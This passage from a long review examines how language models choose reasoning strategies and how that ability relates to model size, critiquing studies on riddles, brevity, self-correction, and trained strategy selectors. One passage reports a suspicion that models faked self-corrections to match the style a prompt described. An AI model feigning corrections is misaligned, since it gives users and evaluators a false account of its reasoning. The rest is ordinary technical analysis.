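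The change in approach between real riddles and look-alikes is a better measure of flexibility than the look-alike score alone, because someone who took every question literally would do very well on the look-alikes. People gave inventive answers to 63.3% of the real riddles and 11.6% of the look-alikes, a drop of about 52 points. The models gave them to 82.7% and 49.7%, respectively, a drop of 33 points. So the models adapted to the altered wording, but less than people did.

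### Memory and the exception of Gemini

Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. Models that could recite more of the riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the look-alike. This suggests that the models often retrieved a familiar answer instead of working one out.

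But a model that has memorized many of the riddles can still avoid the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Opus scored 63 points lower on the look-alikes than on the real riddles, while Gemini scored only 10 points lower. Gemini gave inventive answers to about 98% of the real riddles and 3% of the look-alikes, a much larger shift than people made.

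The reason for Gemini's success is unknown. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, but they describe turning it off only for Qwen3.5, which they did because its replies kept timing out. They left the other models at their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons by default, its score may reflect the benefit of reasoning on these questions. Running all nine models with reasoning on and off would be an inexpensive way to test this.

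The comparison with people is also uneven because the models answered without extended reasoning. They had to give one answer and one sentence of explanation, while the participants had no time limit. The results are therefore closer to a test of first responses. A model with room to reason might start with the horse's name and then take into account that the cowboy left on Monday. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the scores may not describe the systems people use today.

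The experiment gives no sign that larger models are more flexible. Among the three models whose sizes are public, Llama with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 397 billion both solved about half of the look-alikes, and DeepSeek V3.1 with 671 billion solved 39.3%. Claude Opus scored 23 points below Claude Haiku, although Opus belongs to a larger and more expensive line of models. Three open models from three developers are too few to establish a trend, and Gemini's result shows that individual models can differ by far more than any effect of size visible here.

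### When a habit is reasonable

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is a good bet, because nearly every riddle-like question in a model's training data has one. They answer that their conclusion still holds, because the models failed to check whether the particular question had a trick.

The objection partly justifies the models' usual behaviour. Half of the questions in the experiment were look-alikes, but hardly any everyday questions are. People also choose strategies from surface features, as they did in Lieder and Griffiths's sorting experiment. The habit becomes a problem when the model ignores a feature that would have changed the choice. In the cowboy question, that feature is the word "Monday", which takes no effort to check.

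By that standard, the models in the switch puzzles did better, because they responded to both the number of pairs and the rule. Two differences between the experiments might explain this. The switch puzzles were newly generated, so the models had no famous answer to recall, and most of them had room to write out their work. The riddles were well known, and the prompt asked for a single sentence of explanation. If these differences are the cause, models adapt fairly well when they have to work out an answer and poorly when a familiar one is easy to recall. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by giving models altered versions of newly written riddles.

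### Larger models and longer answers

Models also choose how much to write without being told. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) argues that larger models often choose badly. Hakim gave 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better than those with at most 10 billion on 715 problems. The smaller models did better on 115 (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 points.

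Hakim believes that the large models overthought those 115 problems and that the extra elaboration introduced mistakes. Their replies averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for the small models. To test this explanation, Hakim gave the same problems to three small and four large models with different instructions about length. One set of instructions, the brief version, limited replies to under 50 words for mathematics and one sentence of explanation for multiple-choice questions.

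| Instruction | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about length | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Be brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Give only the answer | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and barely affected the small models' accuracy. If overthinking is the cause, large models are worse than small ones at matching the length of their answers to the problem, at least on these questions. There are several reasons to doubt this.

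Hakim chose the 115 problems because the large models had done badly on them. Some of those failures would have happened by chance because of the prompt's exact wording, so almost any rewording would have raised the large models' scores, even without an instruction about length. A fair test would apply the brief prompt to all 1,485 problems, or compare it with a reworded prompt that has no instruction about length.

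Besides asking for brevity, the brief prompt told the model to give the letter of its choice on multiple-choice questions, while the original prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:". The scoring program searched for a letter and counted the reply as wrong if it couldn't find one. Multiple-choice questions made up 68 of the 115 problems, and the improvement was largest on one of those sets, ARC-Easy, where the gap shrank from 71.4 points to 18.8. ARC-Easy tests school science, which models with 70 billion parameters know a good deal about, so a formatting problem seems at least as likely as overthinking to explain the gap. StyleBench's scores on CommonsenseQA probably suffer from the same problem, although there it seems to have hurt the small models most.

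The mathematics problems avoid that difficulty because their prompts did not involve letters. On these problems, the small models led by 13.1 points with the original prompt, and the large models led by 7.7 points with the brief one. This is the study's most persuasive result, but it rests on only 13 problems. Replies also stopped at 512 tokens, so the brief prompt may have helped partly by letting the longest solutions finish.

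The size groups are unclear too. Hakim writes that 11 of the models have at least 70 billion parameters, but the list of models includes only four that large, all versions of Llama. Two of the four "large" models in the brevity experiment, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-67B, are below that threshold. Large models quite plausibly tend to write more than a question needs, and Hakim suggests that human raters may have rewarded thoroughness during training. But this experiment is weak evidence that the tendency grows with size, and even if its results are correct, they apply to only a small minority of problems.

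### Admitting a mistake

A model can also change strategy partway through a problem, when its first attempt is going wrong. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, found that models rarely did this at the start of 2025. They gave several models competition mathematics problems and counted the solutions containing phrases such as "oops" or "I made a mistake". With a basic prompt, or one asking for step-by-step reasoning, fewer than 0.5% of any model's solutions contained these phrases.

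Longer instructions raised the rate substantially. It rose to 12.65% when Llama 3.1 70B was told that it could reflect, backtrack and check its work, and to 25.67% when it was also required to verify its solution. Under this last prompt, the larger Llama models admitted mistakes in 15% to 25% of solutions, while the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 1% to 4%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the rate is related to scale but does not rise steadily with it.

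These rates are a poor measure of adaptability, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to admit. Xiang and colleagues also found that solutions with self-corrections were more likely to end in a wrong answer, and they suspect that models sometimes faked mistakes to match the style described in the prompt. Hard problems could produce the same pattern, since models presumably make more real mistakes on them and also fail more often. The easiest problems provide clearer evidence of imitation, because the instruction to verify often more than doubled the number of tokens on them without improving accuracy.

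Later work makes a simple link with size look even less likely. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) put artificial errors into models' reasoning and measured how often the models recovered. All the models tested, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, could recover to some extent, including models not advertised as able to correct themselves. On one set of competition problems, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B recovered about as often as QwQ-32B-Preview, a smaller reasoning model.

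Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates noticing an error from locating and fixing it, and reports that a Claude model detected 10% of its own errors while the much older GPT-3.5 detected 82%. The paper attributes this gap to differences in architecture. It also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct than the shallow slips of weaker models. If so, when a strong and a weak model each correct their own errors, the results depend on how hard the errors are as well as how good each model is at correcting them. Giving both models the same set of errors avoids this problem, but those errors may be ones that neither model would make.

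### Models that decide how long to reason

Developers now sell models that adjust the length of their reasoning to each request. OpenAI's o1 was an early case. Xiang and colleagues cite results on school competition problems where o1 models wrote about as much as human solvers at the easiest level and far more at harder levels. In November 2025, OpenAI advertised this feature in GPT-5.1, which uses fewer tokens for easy tasks and more for complex ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 for developers with adaptive reasoning capability*.

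In an OpenAI chart described by Aigazine, GPT-5.1 used 57% fewer tokens than GPT-5 at the 10th percentile of difficulty, the same number at the 50th and 71% more at the 90th. GPT-5.1 therefore varies its token use much more than GPT-5 did, but the chart doesn't show whether it uses more tokens on the problems that benefit from longer reasoning. Testing that would require comparing its accuracy on the same problems with short and long reasoning. And if OpenAI ranked the tasks by the length of the replies, the chart shows only that short replies became shorter and long ones longer.

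Anthropic's recent Claude models make a similar choice. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, Claude decides whether to reason before answering, and for how long, based on the complexity of each request. Developers guide this decision by setting one of five effort levels. Claude always reasons at the two highest levels, almost always reasons at "high", the default, and skips reasoning for simple requests at "medium" and "low". AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which covers the same models on Amazon's cloud service, gives the same account. So at the default setting, Claude mostly chooses how much to reason and seldom chooses whether to.

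Anthropic explains how Claude decides but doesn't report how often it decides correctly. The company advises developers to test a sample of their own requests with and without extra instructions and compare quality, speed and cost. It warns that discouraging reasoning may lower quality on tasks that benefit from it. An instruction's effect can also depend on its exact wording, so Anthropic suggests trying more direct phrasing if the first attempt fails. Claude's choice therefore depends partly on how an instruction is worded, even when the meaning is the same, as well as on the problem.

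Users still make part of the choice themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits* reports advice from Vaibhav Srivastav, an OpenAI employee, on choosing settings for a 2026 model. Srivastav recommends the lower levels for quick, clear-cut tasks and the higher ones for complex work or careful checking, and suggests starting low and moving up only when necessary. One setting, "Ultra", splits a task among several agents working in parallel, so users who decide when to use it are choosing a strategy and not just how long the model reasons.

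## Can smaller models be trained to choose?

The small models that chose badly in the self-selection tests had not been trained to choose, so they may have failed because they lacked training or because they were too small. A small model that learns from the results of its choices should come to beat its best fixed strategy if training was all it lacked. If size is the problem, the same training should help a large model much more than a small one.

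A clean test would train several sizes of one model family in the same way and measure how much their choices of strategy improve results, with problem-solving ability held fixed. StyleBench's SFT and GRPO selectors were both versions of Qwen-7B, so they can't show whether the effect of training depends on model size. Other studies have each run part of this test.

### Early attempts

*Orca 2* (2023), from Microsoft Research, tried to teach models with 7 and 13 billion parameters when to use each reasoning strategy. It assumed that a small model may need a different strategy from a large one, such as working step by step where GPT-4 could answer directly. GPT-4 wrote the training answers, following detailed instructions that named a strategy for each kind of task. The researchers deleted those instructions before training the small models on the answers, so the models had to learn to choose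 a strategy from the task alone. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it depends on people matching strategies to tasks beforehand.

*SMART* (2024) replaced the matching with trial and error. It treats the choice as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts, sees the result and acts again. The model tries a strategy and switches to another if the first one fails. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to start with the strategy that worked.

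### A small model that stopped choosing

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two model sizes directly. They trained models in pairs, where one model wrote guidance on how to approach a problem and the other followed it to solve the problem. In their test of choosing, the first model chose whether to break the problem into parts, rewrite it more simply, or leave it unchanged. One pair was two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the other was two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

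The 1-billion-parameter guide soon left every problem unchanged, while the 8-billion-parameter guide kept using different options and chose the more elaborate ones for harder problems. Both pairs had the same kind of training, so this looks like good evidence that choosing requires a larger model.

Wan and colleagues believe that the small guide stopped choosing strategies because this avoided penalties for invalid format. The guide had to write its choice in JSON, a strict notation for data, and they suggest that a small model cannot follow the notation while also exploring different strategies. If so, the experiment measured trouble with formatting rather than poor judgement, as StyleBench did when small models left their answers outside the required box.

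However, the experiment's settings make this explanation doubtful. The researchers used guided decoding, which blocks any token that would break the JSON format, so the small guide should seldom have produced invalid JSON. They also describe no penalty for invalid JSON. The guide's reward is the average accuracy of the solver's attempts, minus one point if its guidance contains a boxed final answer. Leaving the problem unchanged avoids that deduction, but the deduction is meant to stop the guide from giving the answer away. Wan and colleagues report no test of their explanation, such as a run in which the guide writes a single letter instead of JSON.

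Leaving every problem unchanged may have been the right choice for the small guide. If, for example, the small solver gets 30% of the problems right alone and 27% with the guide's advice, training would push the guide towards leaving every problem unchanged, and this would be its best policy. Always making the same choice is a failure only if another choice would have worked better on some problems.

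The published example fits this reading. The problem gives the product of 3t² + 5t + a and 4t² + bt − 2, and asks for a + b. The larger guide advised finding the coefficients of the product and then solving for a and b, which is little more than a restatement of the problem. Its solver correctly got −1. The smaller guide added nothing, and its solver got 10 because it wrote the coefficient of t³ as 3b + 5 instead of 3b + 20. The larger guide's advice would not obviously have prevented this execution error.

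The larger guide's varied choices don't show that it chose well either. Wan and colleagues plot the average difficulty of the problems for which it chose each option, but they don't compare its accuracy with that of a guide that always chooses the same one. The larger guide also had a larger solver, and it may have varied its advice only because that solver could use the advice. Pairing a large guide with a small solver, and a small guide with a large solver, would separate the effects of guide size and solver size. Chen and colleagues did this for tree search.

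Another of their experiments shows that the reward can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its size. They rewarded a Qwen2.5-7B guide for making the solver's answers agree, whether or not those answers were right. The guide began to write out solutions, sometimes including the final answer, and the solver began to check them. One typical checking phrase became 30 times as common as it was under the ordinary reward.

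### Comparing strategies during training

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, train the solving model itself to choose a strategy. For each training problem, the model makes eight attempts under each of four instructions: solve the problem directly, reflect and verify, explore multiple solutions, or adapt. A program picks the instruction that led to the most correct answers, breaking ties in favour of the shortest reasoning, and updates the model using only the eight attempts made under that instruction. It hides the instruction from the model during the update, so the model should learn to use that strategy without being told to.

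Eight attempts per strategy make the comparison less dependent on luck than StyleBench's single reply. The update itself is less direct than the description suggests. As in ordinary GRPO, each attempt receives the score

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The group here contains only attempts made under the winning instruction. Suppose that exploring multiple solutions wins with six correct answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. These scores add up to zero. Training strengthens the successful explorations and weakens the failed ones, but nothing in the formula directly favours exploring over solving directly. If all eight attempts are correct, every score is zero and the model learns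 nothing from the problem, even if the other three instructions failed completely.

Wang and colleagues trained four models on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on MATH-500, GPQA and two years of AIME.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% | 58.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.6% | 58.7% | 3.1 |
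| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 54.6% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 75.3% | 0.8 |

The smallest model gained almost as much as the 7-billion-parameter one, and more than the strongest model. It also started at nearly the same score as the 7-billion-parameter model, because Nvidia had already trained it at length with reinforcement learning. These results show no sign that the training stops working in smaller models, at least down to 1.5 billion parameters.

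They also don't show that the models learned to choose, because the same training could have made them better at solving problems under any strategy. Giving the trained model a fixed instruction helps to check this. The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5% when told to explore multiple solutions, its best fixed strategy, and 58.7% when it used its own approach. Before training, its own approach had scored 0.3 points below its best fixed strategy. So learning to choose may account for a point or so of its gain.

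The same check isn't possible for the 1.5-billion-parameter model because its fixed-instruction scores may be wrong. Its nine scores on AIME and GPQA are identical, in the same order, to those in another table for three versions trained with parts of the method removed. Two unrelated experiments would not produce that match by chance, so at least one of the tables must contain copied figures.

Removing parts of the method gives mixed results for the 7-billion-parameter model too. Wang and colleagues ran these tests with a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point during training, but compared them with their best version, which had none. This comparison makes every removal look harmful. With the penalty in all versions, the full method averaged 45.2% on AIME and GPQA, compared with 46.5% without the step that picks the winning strategy and 44.8% with no variety of instructions.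 Picking the winner did not help at this size, and the whole method added only 0.4 points over training without it.

The models' choice of strategies also changed very little. The 7-billion-parameter model increased its use of multiple solutions from 16.1% to 19.6% on the 2024 AIME and from 10.0% to 12.5% on the 2025 AIME, while its scores rose by 5.0 and 6.7 points. Those increases of 3.5 and 2.5 percentage points are too small to explain the whole gain, even if every additional problem went from wrong to right. The model may have switched strategies on many more problems, with switches in opposite directions cancelling out in the totals, but better execution is the simpler explanation.

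### A difficulty signal inside the model

A small model could have the information it needs to choose a reasoning strategy but not use it. In *DiffAdapt*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in the model's hidden state, the numbers it has computed after reading a question and before writing anything. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to sort questions into three classes using only the final layer of that state. They did not change the model's own weights.

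To label the training questions, the researchers had the model answer each one ten times and measured how often it was right and how uncertain it was as it wrote. Uncertainty is the average entropy over the reply, with entropy at each step given by −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%.

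For Qwen3-4B, a question is "normal" if the model is right at least 88% of the time and its entropy is at most 0.32, and "hard" if the model is right less than 65% of the time. All other questions are "easy", including those the model usually gets right but with high entropy. This odd definition comes from a pattern in several models, whose entropy was high on the simplest problems, 22% to 25% lower on moderately difficult ones, and high again on the hardest. Liu and colleagues take the high entropy on simple problems as a sign of overthinking.

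Each difficulty class has its own strategy. For an easy question, the prompt fills in the model's thinking with a remark that the problem looks straightforward, then ends the thinking. The model gets 40% of the usual token limit. A normal question gets step-by-step reasoning and the full limit. A hard question gets only half the limit, on the theory that the model will probably fail however long it writes. The labels aren't based on comparing the three strategies on the same question, so the probe learns only to predict difficulty, and the researchers chose which strategy goes with each difficulty class.

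Liu and colleagues separately ran all three strategies with Qwen3-4B on eight benchmarks to see how much a perfect choice of strategy could improve performance. Their results for five of the benchmarks are below.

| Benchmark | Easy | Normal | Hard | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.9% | 93.2% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | 82.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 51.0% | 73.6% | 68.6% | 76.9% |
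| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 60.0% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| GPQA | 46.5% | 50.5% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

They report that 82.3% of all the problems benefit most from the easy strategy, but that strategy scored below the normal one on all eight benchmarks, and by more than 43 points on the 2024 AIME. "Benefit most" therefore does not seem to have its ordinary meaning here. If it did, a small model could answer nearly everything briefly and would hardly need to choose.

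The figure is high because of how the oracle assigns problems. It picks the strategy that solves a problem with the fewest tokens, or, if all three fail, the one that failed with the fewest, and that is usually the easy strategy. On the 2024 AIME, the easy strategy solved 5 of the 30 problems and the oracle solved 20. The 10 problems that no strategy solved also count towards the easy strategy whenever it gave the shortest wrong answer. The scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fit a sample of 280 questions. If the other seven benchmarks had their usual numbers of problems, the easy strategy's brief answers solved about 71% of the total, and all three strategies failed on about 14%. About half of the problems the easy strategy solved would be school mathematics from GSM8K.

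On average, the oracle beat the best fixed strategy by 7.2 points for Qwen3-4B, 7.9 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 12.3 for a 7-billion one and 16.2 for an 8-billion one. Liu and colleagues conclude that more capable models benefit more, although the 1.5-billion model gained more than Qwen3-4B. Luck inflates all of these numbers, as it does with any oracle. For Qwen3-4B, the gap was by far the largest on GPQA, where the questions are multiple-choice and lucky guesses are common.

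The probe achieved some of the possible gain. On MMLU-Pro, it beat a fixed-strategy baseline by 5.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 7.4 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although it was trained only on mathematics problems. It also cut Qwen3-4B's token use by 22.4% compared with always using the normal strategy.

The probe therefore found a useful signal of difficulty in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. That signal may reflect only the topic and wording of the question, which a program could read without access to the model. Liu and colleagues also tried the probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Thinkless project. With the largest token limit, accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same with the probe (78.6%) as with the project's own reinforcement learning (78.8%). On MATH-500, reinforcement learning was more accurate (73.5% against 68.3%) but used twice as many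 tokens.

### Twenty-nine examples

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that size does matter. It describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered a substantial part of the performance usually gained through long and expensive reinforcement learning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved only slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of similar reasoning they had not seen in training.

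Twenty-nine examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics, so the large model must already have been able to reason in this way, and the training only made it do so regularly. A second experiment supports this. The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 LoRA, a small add-on that left the original weights unchanged and had 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. The model still improved substantially, so its advantage over the small models was not just that it had more weights to adjust.

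The experiment is a good test of the effect of size because it applies the same training to three models from one family. It is more limited as evidence about choosing, because all the examples show a single way of working, a long chain of thought with checks and second thoughts, and the outcome measured is accuracy. The small models may have learned the style but failed to carry it out, as better prediction without better answers would suggest.

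It also tests a very small amount of training. DeepSeek trained its 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on far more examples of R1's reasoning, and that model scored 84.7% on MATH-500 in tests by Wang and colleagues. A small model can evidently learn to reason this way from enough examples. Size therefore most likely affects how much training a model needs, and the same could be true of choosing a strategy. A large model might choose well after a few examples, or with none, while a small one needs thousands. Nobody has run the 29-example experiment with choice of strategy as the outcome.

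### Separate programs that choose

Another approach is to train a separate program to choose the method and leave the solving model unchanged, as with the router in *Select-then-Solve*. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, EPIC, which picks among 81 methods for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The methods differ in how they search, how many answers they sample and how they combine the answers into one.

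The best method depends on the question, because extra samples can make a right answer more or less likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 50% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. A majority vote over many samples will almost always be right. If the percentages are reversed, the vote will almost always be wrong, while a single answer would be right 30% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues prove bounds on these probabilities and use the bounds in training.

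EPIC turns the question's text into a list of numbers with a small language model of 22.6 million parameters. A further small network places questions and methods on a common map, and EPIC picks the method closest to the question. To train it, the researchers ran all 81 methods on 7,500 problems and scored each result as

u = λa + (1 − λ)(1 − c)

where a is accuracy, c is the cost in tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much accuracy matters compared with cost. Training moves each question towards the method with the highest score.

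With λ set to 1, EPIC solved 89.4% of MATH-500. The best fixed method listed in the paper, which samples 16 answers and keeps the one a separate model scores highest, solved 86.8% and used 45% more tokens. Choosing the right method for every problem from the 81 available would have solved 91.2%, so EPIC achieved more than half of the possible gain over the best fixed method. EPIC's lead amounts to 13 of the 500 problems, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

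This result suggests that choosing a method may not need a large model. If a network with a few tens of millions of parameters can learn to match questions to methods, a language model with a billion parameters should have ample capacity to do the same. The result is not evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can choose, because that model never makes a choice. EPIC also had a record of how 81 methods had done on thousands of problems, which a language model that hasn't been trained to choose lacks. Small models may be short of that experience rather than capacity.

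In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters as a controller that makes choices throughout a solution. After each paragraph of reasoning, the controller reads what the solver has written so far and either lets it continue or inserts a short instruction to be more concise, skip to the necessary steps, or stop and answer. The researchers trained the controller with GRPO. A correct solution earned 1 point, plus up to half a point for being shorter than other correct solutions to the same problem, and a wrong one lost a point.

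The solver's weights never changed, so any gain had to come from the controller. This avoids the main difficulty with StyleBench's GRPO selector and with Wang and colleagues' results, where better choosing and better solving are hard to tell apart.

On the hardest problems in MATH-500, training raised the share of the time that the controller let the solver continue from 0.6% to 77.2%, and reduced the share in which it asked for conciseness from 86.9% to 7.6%. Accuracy rose on all but the easiest of the five difficulty levels, and by 12.5 to 15.2 points on the three hardest. The trained controller also adjusted to difficulty, stopping the solver in 15.0% of its decisions on the easiest problems and 5.0% on the hardest. These results show that a model with 4 billion parameters can learn to make these decisions much better.

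Wen and colleagues also used much larger models as controllers without training them for the task. With no controller, the solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged 58.0% across five benchmarks. The trained controller raised this average to 62.8%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, lowered it to 55.2% and GPT-5.6-Luna lowered it to 47.2%. The large models often shortened the solver's reasoning more than the trained controller did, including on difficult problems.

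So training mattered more than size for this task. Size may still have helped some of the untrained models. Judging by its later gains, the 4-billion-parameter controller probably scored in the mid to high 70s on MATH-500 before training, while the best two of the five large models scored 82.0% and 84.6%.

The comparison with no controller is less reliable. In Wen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 85.2% on MATH-500 and 32.8% on GPQA without a controller, and 88.0% and 42.4% with one. Wang and colleagues measured the same model without a controller at 93.2% and 47.6%, higher than both sets of scores. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern. The two studies used different settings, and the gap may arise because Wen and colleagues cut off more of the long replies. If so, the controller raised accuracy partly by getting the solver to finish in time. That would still be useful,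 but a fixed instruction to be brief might have produced some of the same gain.

The controller's benefit also varied with the solver. Across four benchmarks, it raised the average score of the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by 5.7 points and lowered that of the 32-billion-parameter version by 0.2, while roughly halving the length of both models' replies. The difference may arise because the controller was trained only with the smaller model, or because the larger one needed less help.

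### Results by size

Gains in the table are in percentage points. Where a study changed the solver as well as the choice of strategy, the gain compares the trained model's own choice with the best fixed strategy for that same model.

| Study | Model size | Training signal | Gain over the best fixed strategy | Several sizes compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | Accuracy of the solver's answers | Not reported | Yes, but guide and solver grew together |
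| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 to 8 billion | Correct answers under the best of four instructions | 1.2 at 7 billion; unclear at 1.5 billion | Yes, but with different earlier training |
| Liu and colleagues | Small probe; solvers of 1.5 to 8 billion | Labels based on accuracy and entropy | 5.8 at 7 billion and 7.4 at 8 billion on MMLU-Pro, over one fixed baseline | Yes, but from different families |
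| *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* | 1.5, 7 and 32 billion | Imitation of as few as 29 examples | None measured, as the models had no choice to make | Yes, within one family |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 22.6 million plus a small network; solver of 7 billion | Accuracy and cost of 81 methods | 2.6 on MATH-500 | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Controller of 4 billion; solvers of 7 to 32 billion | Accuracy, then length | 5.7 with the 7-billion solver and −0.2 with the 32-billion one, over no controller | Solvers only |

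## Do reasoning abilities appear suddenly or gradually as models grow?

Guo and colleagues wrote that the ability to choose a strategy seems to emerge with model size. Researchers had been arguing about the word "emerge" since 2022. The argument began with reasoning strategies such as chain-of-thought, and much of what researchers learned from it about measurement also applies to choosing a strategy.

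### Chain-of-thought in 2022

Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on models with about 350 million to 540 billion parameters. The table shows GSM8K scores for two families of Google models.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
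| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Three small GPT models from OpenAI also did worse with chain-of-thought, so the method lowered the GSM8K score of every model under 10 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues describe the small models' reasoning as fluent but illogical. They conclude that chain-of-thought helps only at around 100 billion parameters, and they call it emergent because the small models' scores did not predict the larger models' gains.

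Their own results suggest a lower and less definite threshold. Chain-of-thought tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters, and it raised even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's scores on the other four mathematics sets by 1.5 to 4.3 points.

Chain-of-thought probably lowered small models' scores partly because some replies had no readable answer. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options, chain-of-thought took the smallest LaMDA model from 23.5% to 8.3%, below the 20% expected from guessing. StyleBench's CommonsenseQA scores have the same problem.

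A companion paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. Three-digit addition appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no size of GPT-3 did better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. PaLM, with a similar design, later succeeded at 540 billion parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues warn that better training data could let smaller models acquire the same abilities.

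### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and an answer counts as correct only if every step is right. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-step accuracy raised to the fifth power.

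| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 of 5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4 of 5 | 33% |
| 90% | 4.5 of 5 | 59% |
| 95% | 4.75 of 5 | 77% |

A model that gets each step right half the time appears to have almost no ability on this test. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With ten steps, the same model would get a fully correct answer on about one problem in a thousand. On a test of 500 problems, it would more often than not solve none, and researchers might report that the ability was absent.

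Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to size through the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. In their illustration, the loss of a model with N parameters is

L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is positive and α is negative, so the loss falls smoothly as N grows. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−L(N)), and the probability of getting k tokens right is roughly pᵏ. Nothing in these formulas jumps, but when k is large, pᵏ stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs quickly.

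To test whether the scoring method can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, researchers gave arithmetic problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear abruptly. When they scored the same replies by how many tokens would have to change to make them right, performance improved smoothly as the models grew. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

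Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claims relied on either exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, or multiple-choice grading. That share would mean less if most of the tests used those two scores anyway. Multiple-choice grading creates jumps even without long answers, because it credits a model only if it assigns the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 45% to 55% changes the mark from 0 to 1. The LaMDA models' jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which is based on the probabilities themselves.

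Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the correct answers while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

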